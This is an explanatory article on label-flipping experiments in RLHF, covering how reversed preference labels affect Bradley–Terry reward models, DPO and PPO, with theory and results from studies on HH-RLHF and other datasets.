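# What flipped preference labels do to reward models and the policies trained on them

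## What is a label-flipping experiment?

A label-flipping experiment tests how well language model training holds up when some of the human judgments it relies on are wrong. Researchers start with a dataset in which people have marked the better response in each pair. They reverse a chosen fraction of these labels, train on the altered data, and measure how much worse the result is than with the original data. They repeat this at several fractions to see how the damage varies with the share of flipped labels.

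Label-flipping experiments are part of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. These methods rely on human comparisons, which are imperfect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as judgments rather than ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable people may disagree, and a confident wrong answer may win. A real dataset therefore contains some wrong labels, called baseline noise, before an experimenter changes anything. Nobody has a list of those errors, so researchers cannot remove them all and measure the improvement. They can more easily add errors, and they know how many they added.

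### How one comparison reaches the model

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 169,000 comparisons of AI assistant responses in conversations with a person. One prompt asks why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The first response explains, with some hedging, that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that its association with the Devil may have passed to Lucifer. The second says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed this pair to a study participant, who picked the first response.

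Suppose that the dataset's own annotator made the same choice. The dataset would then store a preference pair, made up of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The pair doesn't include a score, a reason, or any sign of whether the annotator found the choice easy or just guessed.

A reward model turns many such records into a numerical score for any response. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in full, developers take a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations and add a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect those numbers with the comparisons they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives the probability that a judge picks response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ as

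$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores counts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 4 means 98%. Some disagreement is thus part of the formula from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, describes observed preferences under this model as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths, so an annotator who now and then picks the slightly weaker of two close responses does nothing that the model rules out.

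Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of 2 costs 0.13, a margin of 0 costs 0.69, and a margin of −2, where the reward model puts the pair in the wrong order with some confidence, costs 2.13.

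Flipping the label changes one thing in the record, which is the order of the two responses:

| | Original label | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Why is Lucifer referred to as the "morning star"? | Why is Lucifer referred to as the "morning star"? |
| Chosen | Venus shines in the morning sky, and its association with the Devil may have passed to Lucifer | Lucifer is a planet, the brightest object at night apart from the moon and the sun |
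| Rejected | Lucifer is a planet, the brightest object at night apart from the moon and the sun | Venus shines in the morning sky, and its association with the Devil may have passed to Lucifer |

Nothing in the altered record shows that its label was flipped. If the reward model already scores the Venus response 2 points higher, the loss on this pair jumps from 0.13 to 2.13, and the training step pushes the scores in the wrong direction. The strength of the push on the margin between the scores is one minus the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. It is therefore 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one, about seven times as strong. The other labels counteract this because most of them are still correct.

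### From the reward model to the policy

The reward model is a means to an end. The language model that writes the responses is the policy, and developers commonly improve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The full objective includes a brake:

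$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the starting model's. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

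Best-of-$n$ is a simpler way to use the same scores. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the top one without changing any weights. Researchers like it for experiments because it takes little compute and they can select more strongly for high reward-model scores by raising $n$. Wu used values of $n$ up to 64.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the policy which maximizes the objective above has a known mathematical form. Turned round, that form expresses the reward through the policy:

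$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses nothing except the difference between two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

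$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair in the opposite order. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly, and in our example it would make the policy more likely to claim that Lucifer is a planet. With PPO or best-of-n, a flipped label can affect the policy's output only through the reward model's scores.

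### Running the experiment

Wu's label-flipping experiment is a good example because it changes very little apart from the labels. It used the HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. The flip rate is the fraction of preference pairs whose chosen and rejected labels the experimenter swaps, and Wu chose rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. At 30%, Wu picked 48,240 training pairs at random and swapped the labels in each. These flips are uniform, meaning that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, whether the comparison is easy or close.

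Wu kept the original labels on the test pairs. If Wu had flipped 30% of those too, a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would have scored only 70%, so a low score could have come from the flipped test labels rather than from damage to the reward model.

Wu then trained two kinds of reward model at each flip rate, one from DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text encoder with 86 million parameters, and one from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion. Because training involves chance and a single run could mislead, Wu repeated the DeBERTa runs with five random seeds and the Gemma runs with three, for a total of 40 reward models for the uniform flips alone. Finally, Wu scored each model on the untouched test pairs and plotted the results against the flip rate. One measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher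 score. Guessing gets 50%.

Other experiments also test the policy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which proposes a training method meant to withstand flips, tracked accuracy as the flip rate rose and also had the trained policy and its starting model each answer 1,000 test prompts. Researchers use such answers to compute a win rate, the share of prompts on which the policy's response beats a stated comparison model's.

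The meaning of a flip rate depends on how pairs are chosen for flipping and, much more, on where the original labels come from. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flip each pair independently with probability $p$ instead of swapping an exact share. This hardly matters on a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, because at $p = 0.3$ the number of flips would typically be within a couple of hundred of 48,240, the exact 30% share. Both Wu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues flipped labels that came with public datasets, so their 0% condition still contains the baseline noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, first used a gold reward model, which the experiment treats as the truth, to produce every label, so their 0% condition has no errors by that standard. A 20% flip rate is therefore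 all of the noise in their experiment, whereas in the other two it is applied to labels that already contain an unknown number of mistakes.

### Flipping a label is not randomizing it

Much of the older research on wrong labels comes from image classification, and its percentages do not carry over to preference labels. Shen and colleagues note that those experiments replace the true label with a random one. With ten image categories, a random label is wrong 90% of the time, but a preference pair has only two possible labels, so a random one is wrong half the time. Replacing 20% of preference labels at random therefore flips only about 10% of them, and in general a replacement rate of $q$ gives a flip rate of $q/2$.

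The two scales also have different maximum flip rates. Replacing every label with a random one gives a flip rate of 50%, and the labels then carry no information about which response is better. Flipping every label gives a rate of 100%. That dataset is as informative as the original, but with every preference reversed, so a reward model that learned it perfectly would rank every pair backwards. This is why experimenters seldom go beyond 50%.

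Christiano and colleagues assumed random replacement when fitting their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which turns the predicted probability of a choice from $P$ into $0.9P + 0.05$. Under this assumption, people reverse 5% of their clear preferences, and no prediction can rise above 95%. They reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of slipping, whereas in the plain Bradley–Terry model that chance shrinks to zero when one option is far better. They were allowing for errors they expected in their data, and did not corrupt any labels as an experiment.

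### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Alongside human raters, they used a synthetic oracle, a program that looked up the true reward of two short clips and always named the better one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) varied how often such an oracle chose the wrong clip. Human annotators in that study had mislabelled between 5 and 10% of comparisons. Errors at that level made little difference in most of the games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

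In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues made simulated error a standard test for robotics. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as the first benchmark for learning from preferences that didn't need costly human feedback. It included two simulated walking tasks and two robotic arm tasks. Lee and colleagues replaced people with simulated teachers, each of which departed from perfect judgment in one way. One gave more weight to the end of a clip than the beginning, another skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, and the "Mistake" teacher reversed the correct preference with probability 0.1. Because the true reward was available, they could report an agent's performance as a fraction of what it achieved when trained directly on that reward. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well on correct labels but often did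 poorly when the teacher could give wrong ones.

Random flips were brought to language models partly to make simulations realistic. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with prompted language models and reversed 25% of the resulting preferences, to imitate how a person may judge similar cases differently on different occasions. They wanted a faithful substitute for human data and did not set out to measure how damage changes with the flip rate. Gao and colleagues did measure this, but they had to adapt B-Pref, which was built for robotics and used different training algorithms. They argued that several of its teachers made no sense for text, because people do not usually judge a text by its last few lines and text annotation tasks usually do not allow ties. They kept the teacher that makes random mistakes and used it to set error rates from 5% to 50%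 in steps of five points, training a policy with DPO at each rate.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues reported that, across four public datasets, reward models perform just as well until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped. Puzzlingly, Gao and colleagues reported the same year that ten percentage points of additional noise can lower a policy's win rate by thirty points.

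## What should random flips do in theory?

Probability theory predicts that if every label is equally likely to be flipped and data are plentiful, a reward model should keep nearly all of its pairwise accuracy at moderate flip rates, then lose it quickly as the rate nears 50%. Shen and colleagues found something close to this.

### How flips change the odds

Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and that an experimenter then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label can end up favoring A in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the experimenter left the label alone, or the annotator chose B and the experimenter flipped it. The probability that the label favors A is therefore

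$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Random flips multiply every preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 0.6, so a 90% preference becomes 74%. The majority still favors the same response as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a policy that perfectly minimizes the DPO loss on flipped data ends up with exactly these shrunken probabilities.

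Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces the log-odds of a 90% preference by more than half, from 2.20 to 1.05. For a 60% preference, the log-odds fall by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24. The flips also keep any preference from exceeding 80%, so no margin can exceed 1.39, however much better one response is.

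The compressed margins also no longer add up. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives each step a margin of about 2.2, so A leads C by about 4.4. With 20% flips, each step shrinks to about 1.05, but A's lead over C shrinks to about 1.34, less than the 2.1 that the two steps add up to. No set of three scores fits all three comparisons, so a reward model has to compromise even with unlimited data. It can still put A, B and C in the right order, and pairwise accuracy measures only the order.

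### Why accuracy should fall late

With a finite number of labels, a weaker preference is harder to detect. The random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If flips cut the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, the error has to shrink by the same factor to keep the same precision, which takes

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. The table applies this to a 90% preference. Its fourth column imagines 25 independent labels on the same question and gives the chance that most of them favor the better response.

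| Flip rate | One label favors the better response | Log-odds | Most of 25 labels favor it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | over 99% | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | over 99% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | over 99% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 95% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 79% | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 66% | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | no amount suffices |

As the flip rate rises, single labels steadily become less reliable, but the majority label stays almost as reliable up to 20% and then gets worse quickly. The same arithmetic applies to a whole dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, Wu's 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF should be about as informative as 58,000 pairs with their original labels. That number should fall to about 26,000 at 30%, 6,400 at 40%, and 1,600 at 45%. A flip rate of 20% should barely hurt a reward model that learns little from its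 last hundred thousand pairs.

The multiplier is a rule of thumb that is accurate for choices that were close to even but too low for clear ones, because their original labels varied little. With 20% of labels flipped, estimating a 90% preference as precisely as before takes about six times as many labels, compared with a multiplier of 2.8.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same multiplier for language model training. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the error in the policy's parameters grows by a factor on the order of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so offsetting the flips takes on the order of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data. The proof covers a simplified policy and a modified DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate. Plain DPO has no such guarantee, because more data doesn't undo the compression of its margins.

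A better algorithm could not avoid the extra error that random flips cause, according to a result from privacy research. Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents by having them give a false answer with a fixed probability, a technique called randomized response. Applied to preference labels, this is uniform flipping. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, prove a lower limit on the error of any method that estimates Bradley–Terry rewards from such labels. As the flip rate approaches 50%, that limit grows at the same rate as the multiplier above.

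### Adding flips to labels that are already partly wrong

Suppose that baseline noise makes 25 of every 100 labels wrong before any flips, roughly the level that Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite for HH-RLHF. An experimenter who flips 20% at random will hit 5 of the wrong labels, which become right, and 15 of the right ones, which become wrong. The total is 25 − 5 + 15 = 35 wrong labels, not 45. In general, baseline noise $b$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$ combine to

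$$b + \varepsilon - 2b\varepsilon.$$

The shrinkage factors multiply. Baseline noise of 25% gives a factor of 0.5 and a 20% flip rate gives 0.6, so together they give 0.3, the factor for 35% wrong labels. If the baseline errors are random too, a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped always needs 2.8 times as much data to match the unflipped dataset, whatever the baseline noise was. But baseline noise already reduces the information in the dataset. At 25% noise, 160,800 pairs are equivalent to only about 40,000 clean ones before any flips, and about 14,500 after 20% flips.

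Baseline noise in the test labels also makes the measured accuracy curve flatter than the true one. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a ten-point drop in true accuracy, from 100% to 90%, appears as a five-point drop, from 75% to 70%.

### What the prediction takes for granted

The derivation assumes that flips are independent of one another and of what the responses contain, so the errors favor no particular kind of response and cancel out. Suppose instead that annotators always choose wrongly in one recognizable fifth of the pairs, such as those where the worse response is much longer. The overall error rate is still 20%, but every label in that fifth is wrong, and more data will only reinforce the reward model's mistake. The flip rate that matters is that of the individual pair. As *When Human Preferences Flip* explains, a pair whose label has a 50% chance of being wrong carries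 no signal, and above 50% the signal favors the wrong response.

But some lopsided errors are harmless. Annotators might wrongly pick the left response 30% of the time when the right one is better, and wrongly pick the right response only 10% of the time when the left one is better. If the better response is equally likely to appear on either side, every pair has an average error rate of 20%, the same as with uniform flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this equivalence.

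Another assumption is that there is enough data for the errors to average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless choice. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory also predicts that trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons. The experiment supports the idea that plentiful data can make up for a lot of random error, although its errors fell mostly on close pairs, unlike uniform flips.

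The prediction also fails if the model memorizes. Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so there is no majority label, and a reward model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs. A model that instead memorized every label and judged a new pair by copying the label of the most similar pair it had seen would do no averaging. If its accuracy was $a$ before a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels were flipped, it would be $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$ afterwards, which moves in a straight line to 50% as $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.5. With a starting accuracy of 70%, a 30% flip rate would reduce it to 58%. A long flat stretch in a measured accuracy curve therefore suggests averaging, while a steady decline from the first few flips suggests copying.

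It is hard to protect a model from flipped labels by detecting them. Liang and colleagues calculate how close DPO must be to its ideal solution before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one. If 30% of labels are flipped and annotators prefer one response 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their ideal values, which they consider hard to achieve during training. Even knowing the true rewards would not reveal every flip, because an annotator may have made the less common choice. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or intact and the true margin is 2.20, the best possible guess about whether that one label was flipped is wrong 10% of the time.

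Results depend on how a model trains on the labels as well as how much information they contain. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on the original labels. The corrected loss reached 0.99 on the same flipped data, so the labels still contained enough information for the task.

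### A proof for short training runs

Developers usually stop preference training after a few passes through the data, partly to avoid memorization. Im and Li's proof covers this early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and doesn't assume that the model reaches the minimum of its loss. The proof applies to DPO and to two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC.

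Im and Li consider two kinds of noise. In what they call mislabeled data, every label flips with the same probability, as in the derivation above. In uncertain data, the chance of an error depends on how close the two responses are. They divide the true reward margin by a constant $\omega$ before converting it to a probability, so a larger $\omega$ brings every choice closer to a coin toss. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same kind of noise and gives an example in which doubling the constant lowers the share of correct labels for a pair from 90% to 75%. Uniform flips at a rate of about 19% would have the same effect on that pair, but they would do much more damage to easier comparisons. They would lower a 99% preference to 81%, while doubling the constant would lower it only to 91%.

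To make the mathematics tractable, Im and Li use a simple task. Each prompt is a point on a sphere, and the points form two clusters around different directions. In one cluster the right answer is one token, and in the other it is another token. The proof describes training of the model's last layer. Its main quantities are the number of examples $N$, the dimension $d$ of the space, and the concentration $\gamma$, which is higher when the clusters are tighter. If the cluster directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new examples that the model gets wrong stays below

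$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The flip rate doesn't appear in the error limit on the left. It affects only the condition on the right, which describes the flat part of the curve. Solving that condition for $N$ shows that, for loosely concentrated data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithms. This is the earlier multiplier with an extra factor of $1/\gamma^2$ for loose clusters.

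Im and Li also prove that the error curve is nearly straight close to a flip rate of 50%. Flipping one set of labels would push the model, at every step, in exactly the opposite direction from flipping all the others instead, so the two resulting models would disagree on every example. The average errors at any two flip rates that add up to 100%, such as 40% and 60%, must therefore also add up to 100%. A smooth curve with this symmetry has zero curvature at 50%.

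The theorem is more useful for describing the shape of the curve than for locating the drop. Its full version requires the angle between the two cluster directions to be at least 157° but below a limit that depends on $N$, and both conditions can hold only if $N$ is above roughly 26 billion. Im and Li also expect the result to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with the average in place of $\varepsilon$. That seems doubtful when the errors are concentrated in one recognizable kind of pair.

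Their experiments nevertheless show the predicted pattern on far smaller datasets. In simulations with $N$ between 200 and 2,000, they raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 points and averaged 100 runs at each setting. Accuracy fell slowly at first when the clusters were tight or the data plentiful, and almost linearly as the flip rate neared 50%.

They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on statements that express a particular attitude. They compared two attitudes, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades". In the model's internal representations, the distance between the averages for positive and negative statements was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades also held up to a higher flip rate, with all three training methods and both kinds of noise.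 The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements most widely and withstood mislabeling best, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both measures. These tasks have short answers and clean original labels. Comparing two long chat responses is likely to be closer to the poorly separated case, where the theory predicts an earlier decline.

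## How far does reward model accuracy fall as labels are flipped?

On chat data, flipping 25 to 30% of the training labels often lowers a reward model's pairwise accuracy by only two to five points. Researchers have called reward models robust because of results like this, but a five-point drop can be a quarter of the model's gain over guessing, since guessing scores 50% and many reward models in these experiments start at only 67 to 77%.

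### The curve from 0 to 50%

In Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, compared with training on the original labels, DeBERTa lost 0.9 points of accuracy when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%. Its accuracy at 50% was no better than chance, so its accuracy with the original labels was about 67.4%.

Accuracy fell faster as the flip rate rose, as the theory predicts. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, raising it to 20% lowered accuracy by another 1.6, and raising it to 30% by another 2.0. Between 30% and 50%, accuracy fell by more than six points for every ten-point increase in the flip rate. A model that copied the label of the most similar training pair would have lost about 3.5 points at a 10% flip rate and 10.4 at 30%. DeBERTa lost less than half as much at both rates, so it must have been averaging over many labels.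 It probably helped that DeBERTa saw each pair only once in training, because a single pass gives a model little chance to memorize.

Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" when one-sixth to one-third of the labels are flipped. That is reasonable at the lower end of the range. With 8,552 test pairs, measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, so a developer with one trained model would hardly notice a drop of one or two points. At 30%, however, DeBERTa had lost 4.5 points, or 26% of its original 17.4-point advantage over guessing.

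### Why accuracy holds up

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so a reward margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 4. Uniform flips shrink the margins toward zero without reversing them. As the flip rate rose in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved toward 50%, but the reward models mostly ranked the responses in the same order.

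Flipped labels reduce accuracy because they shrink the margin between two responses' scores, while limited training data leaves some random error in that margin. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.3. For a clear pair, where annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, the ideal margin is 2.20, and the model practically always gets the order right. For a close pair, where they prefer one response only 60% of the time, the ideal margin is 0.41, and the model is right about 91% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks these margins to 0.66 and 0.16. With the same random error, the model still orders the clear pair correctly 99% of the time, but it orders the close pair correctly only 70% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from close pairs, so a test set with many of them should show a larger drop.

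### Percent of peak accuracy

The claim that reward models tolerate 30 to 40% flips comes from Shen and colleagues. Besides HH-RLHF, they used UltraFeedback, in which AI models wrote and ranked the responses, PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and votes by visitors to LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. On each dataset they trained four reward models, starting from OPT-350m, TinyLlama with 1 billion parameters, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion. They expressed accuracy at a 30% flip rate as a percentage of each model's peak:

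| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant". But percent of peak makes the losses look small, because even a coin toss keeps most of the peak. If a reward model peaks at 70%, guessing scores 71% of that peak, so the useful part of the scale runs only from 71 to 100%. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over chance that survives. For a peak accuracy $a$ and a fraction $f$ of the peak kept, that share is

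$$\frac{fa - 0.5}{a - 0.5}.$$

Shen and colleagues show their peak accuracies only on a graph, so the next table gives this share for four plausible peaks.

| Percent of peak kept at 30% flips | Peak of 65% | Peak of 70% | Peak of 75% | Peak of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% (Llama 2 base on HH-RLHF, the lowest) | 9% | 26% | 37% | 44% |
| 88.6% (OPT-350m on HH-RLHF) | 51% | 60% | 66% | 70% |
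| 92.7% (Llama 2 chat on HH-RLHF) | 68% | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| 95.4% (TinyLlama on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, the highest) | 80% | 84% | 86% | 88% |

If the Llama 2 base model peaked at 70%, it fell to 55% on HH-RLHF and lost about three-quarters of its gain. A model that memorized every wrong label would have lost only 60%, and the Llama 2 base model did worse than that unless it peaked above 77%. A poor training run is a likely explanation. The published results give one number for each combination, with no measure of how much repeated runs differ, so the 78.9% figure deserves little weight by itself. Apart from the two low results for this model, the other 14 imply that the models partly tolerated wrong labels, keeping between half and nine-tenths of their gain, assuming these peaks.

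### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels contain baseline noise too, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. If a fraction $b$ of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model's measured accuracy $m$ depends on its true accuracy $a$ in the same way that a flipped preference depends on the original one:

$$m - \tfrac12 = (1-2b)\left(a - \tfrac12\right).$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%. It matches a correct label on 67.5% of the pairs and a wrong label on another 2.5%.

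Random errors in the test labels thus shrink the gain over chance by the same factor before and after the training labels are flipped. The factor cancels when one gain is divided by the other, so these errors don't affect the share of the gain kept, but they do affect the percent of peak accuracy kept. If 25% of the HH-RLHF test labels are wrong, DeBERTa's measured fall from 67.4% to 62.9% corresponds to a true fall from 84.8% to 75.8%. The true drop is then 9 points instead of 4.5, and the model keeps 89% of its peak accuracy instead of 93%. It keeps 74% of its gain over chance in both cases.

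Estimates of the baseline noise in HH-RLHF vary widely. Wu puts it at 10 to 15%, which would make DeBERTa's true drop about 6 points. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate 39% using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. Their estimate is probably too high. If 39% of the test comparisons were wrong at random, no model could be expected to score more than 61%, but DeBERTa scored about 67%. The likely reason is that Pan and colleagues score each response separately. A rejected response can be good but still worse than the one it was compared with, so its label may look wrong even though the comparison was right.

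The correction also assumes that errors in the test labels are random. If annotators wrongly favor longer responses and the reward model learns to do the same, it will agree with their mistakes, and its measured accuracy may be higher than its true accuracy.

### Results from 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models as baselines for a new kind of reward model, with and without flipping 25% of the labels. They used models with about 2 billion parameters from two generations of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The training data came from Unified-Feedback, a large mixed collection of preference pairs. They tested the reward models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench, which averages accuracy over its Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning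 categories.

| Model | Training pairs | Held-out accuracy, 0% → 25% flips | RewardBench average, 0% → 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Gemma | 40,000 | 68.8% → 66.0% | 64.5% → 61.1% |
| First-generation Gemma | 400,000 | 72.1% → 69.5% | 68.2% → 67.3% |
| Second-generation Gemma | 40,000 | 74.5% → 71.2% | 75.7% → 67.5% |
| Second-generation Gemma | 400,000 | 76.6% → 74.5% | 77.5% → 76.4% |

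Flipping labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.1 to 3.3 points, and the models kept 85 to 92% of their gain over chance. The losses on RewardBench depended much more on the amount of data. They were 3.4 and 8.2 points with 40,000 pairs, but about one point with 400,000.

Extra data made up for the flips almost as well as the theory suggests. On both tests, 400,000 pairs with a quarter of the labels flipped did at least as well as 40,000 pairs with the original labels. According to the data multiplier, the flipped set should match about 100,000 unflipped pairs. If held-out accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of the data, 100,000 unflipped pairs would give 70.1% for the first-generation model and 75.3% for the second. The actual results were 0.6 and 0.8 points lower. This may be because the multiplier underestimates how much extra data is needed when preferences are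 clear. The models also trained on the data twice, which gave them some chance to memorize wrong labels.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that learns from the strength of a preference as well as its direction. They used the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which annotators rate each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The sign shows which response is better, and 0 is a tie. The model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, learns where on its reward scale one level ends and the next begins. To add noise, the researchers replaced a share of the ratings with random draws from the seven levels.

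Their percentages are replacement rates and need converting. If the original rating favors one response, a random draw favors the other with a probability of three in seven and is a tie with a probability of one in seven. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses about 10.7% of them and turns another 3.6% into ties. A reversal rate of 10.7% slightly understates the damage because of those ties, and the direction of the labels ends up about as informative as it would be after 12.5% uniform flips. The RewardBench results were as follows:

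| Ratings replaced | Ratings reversed | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

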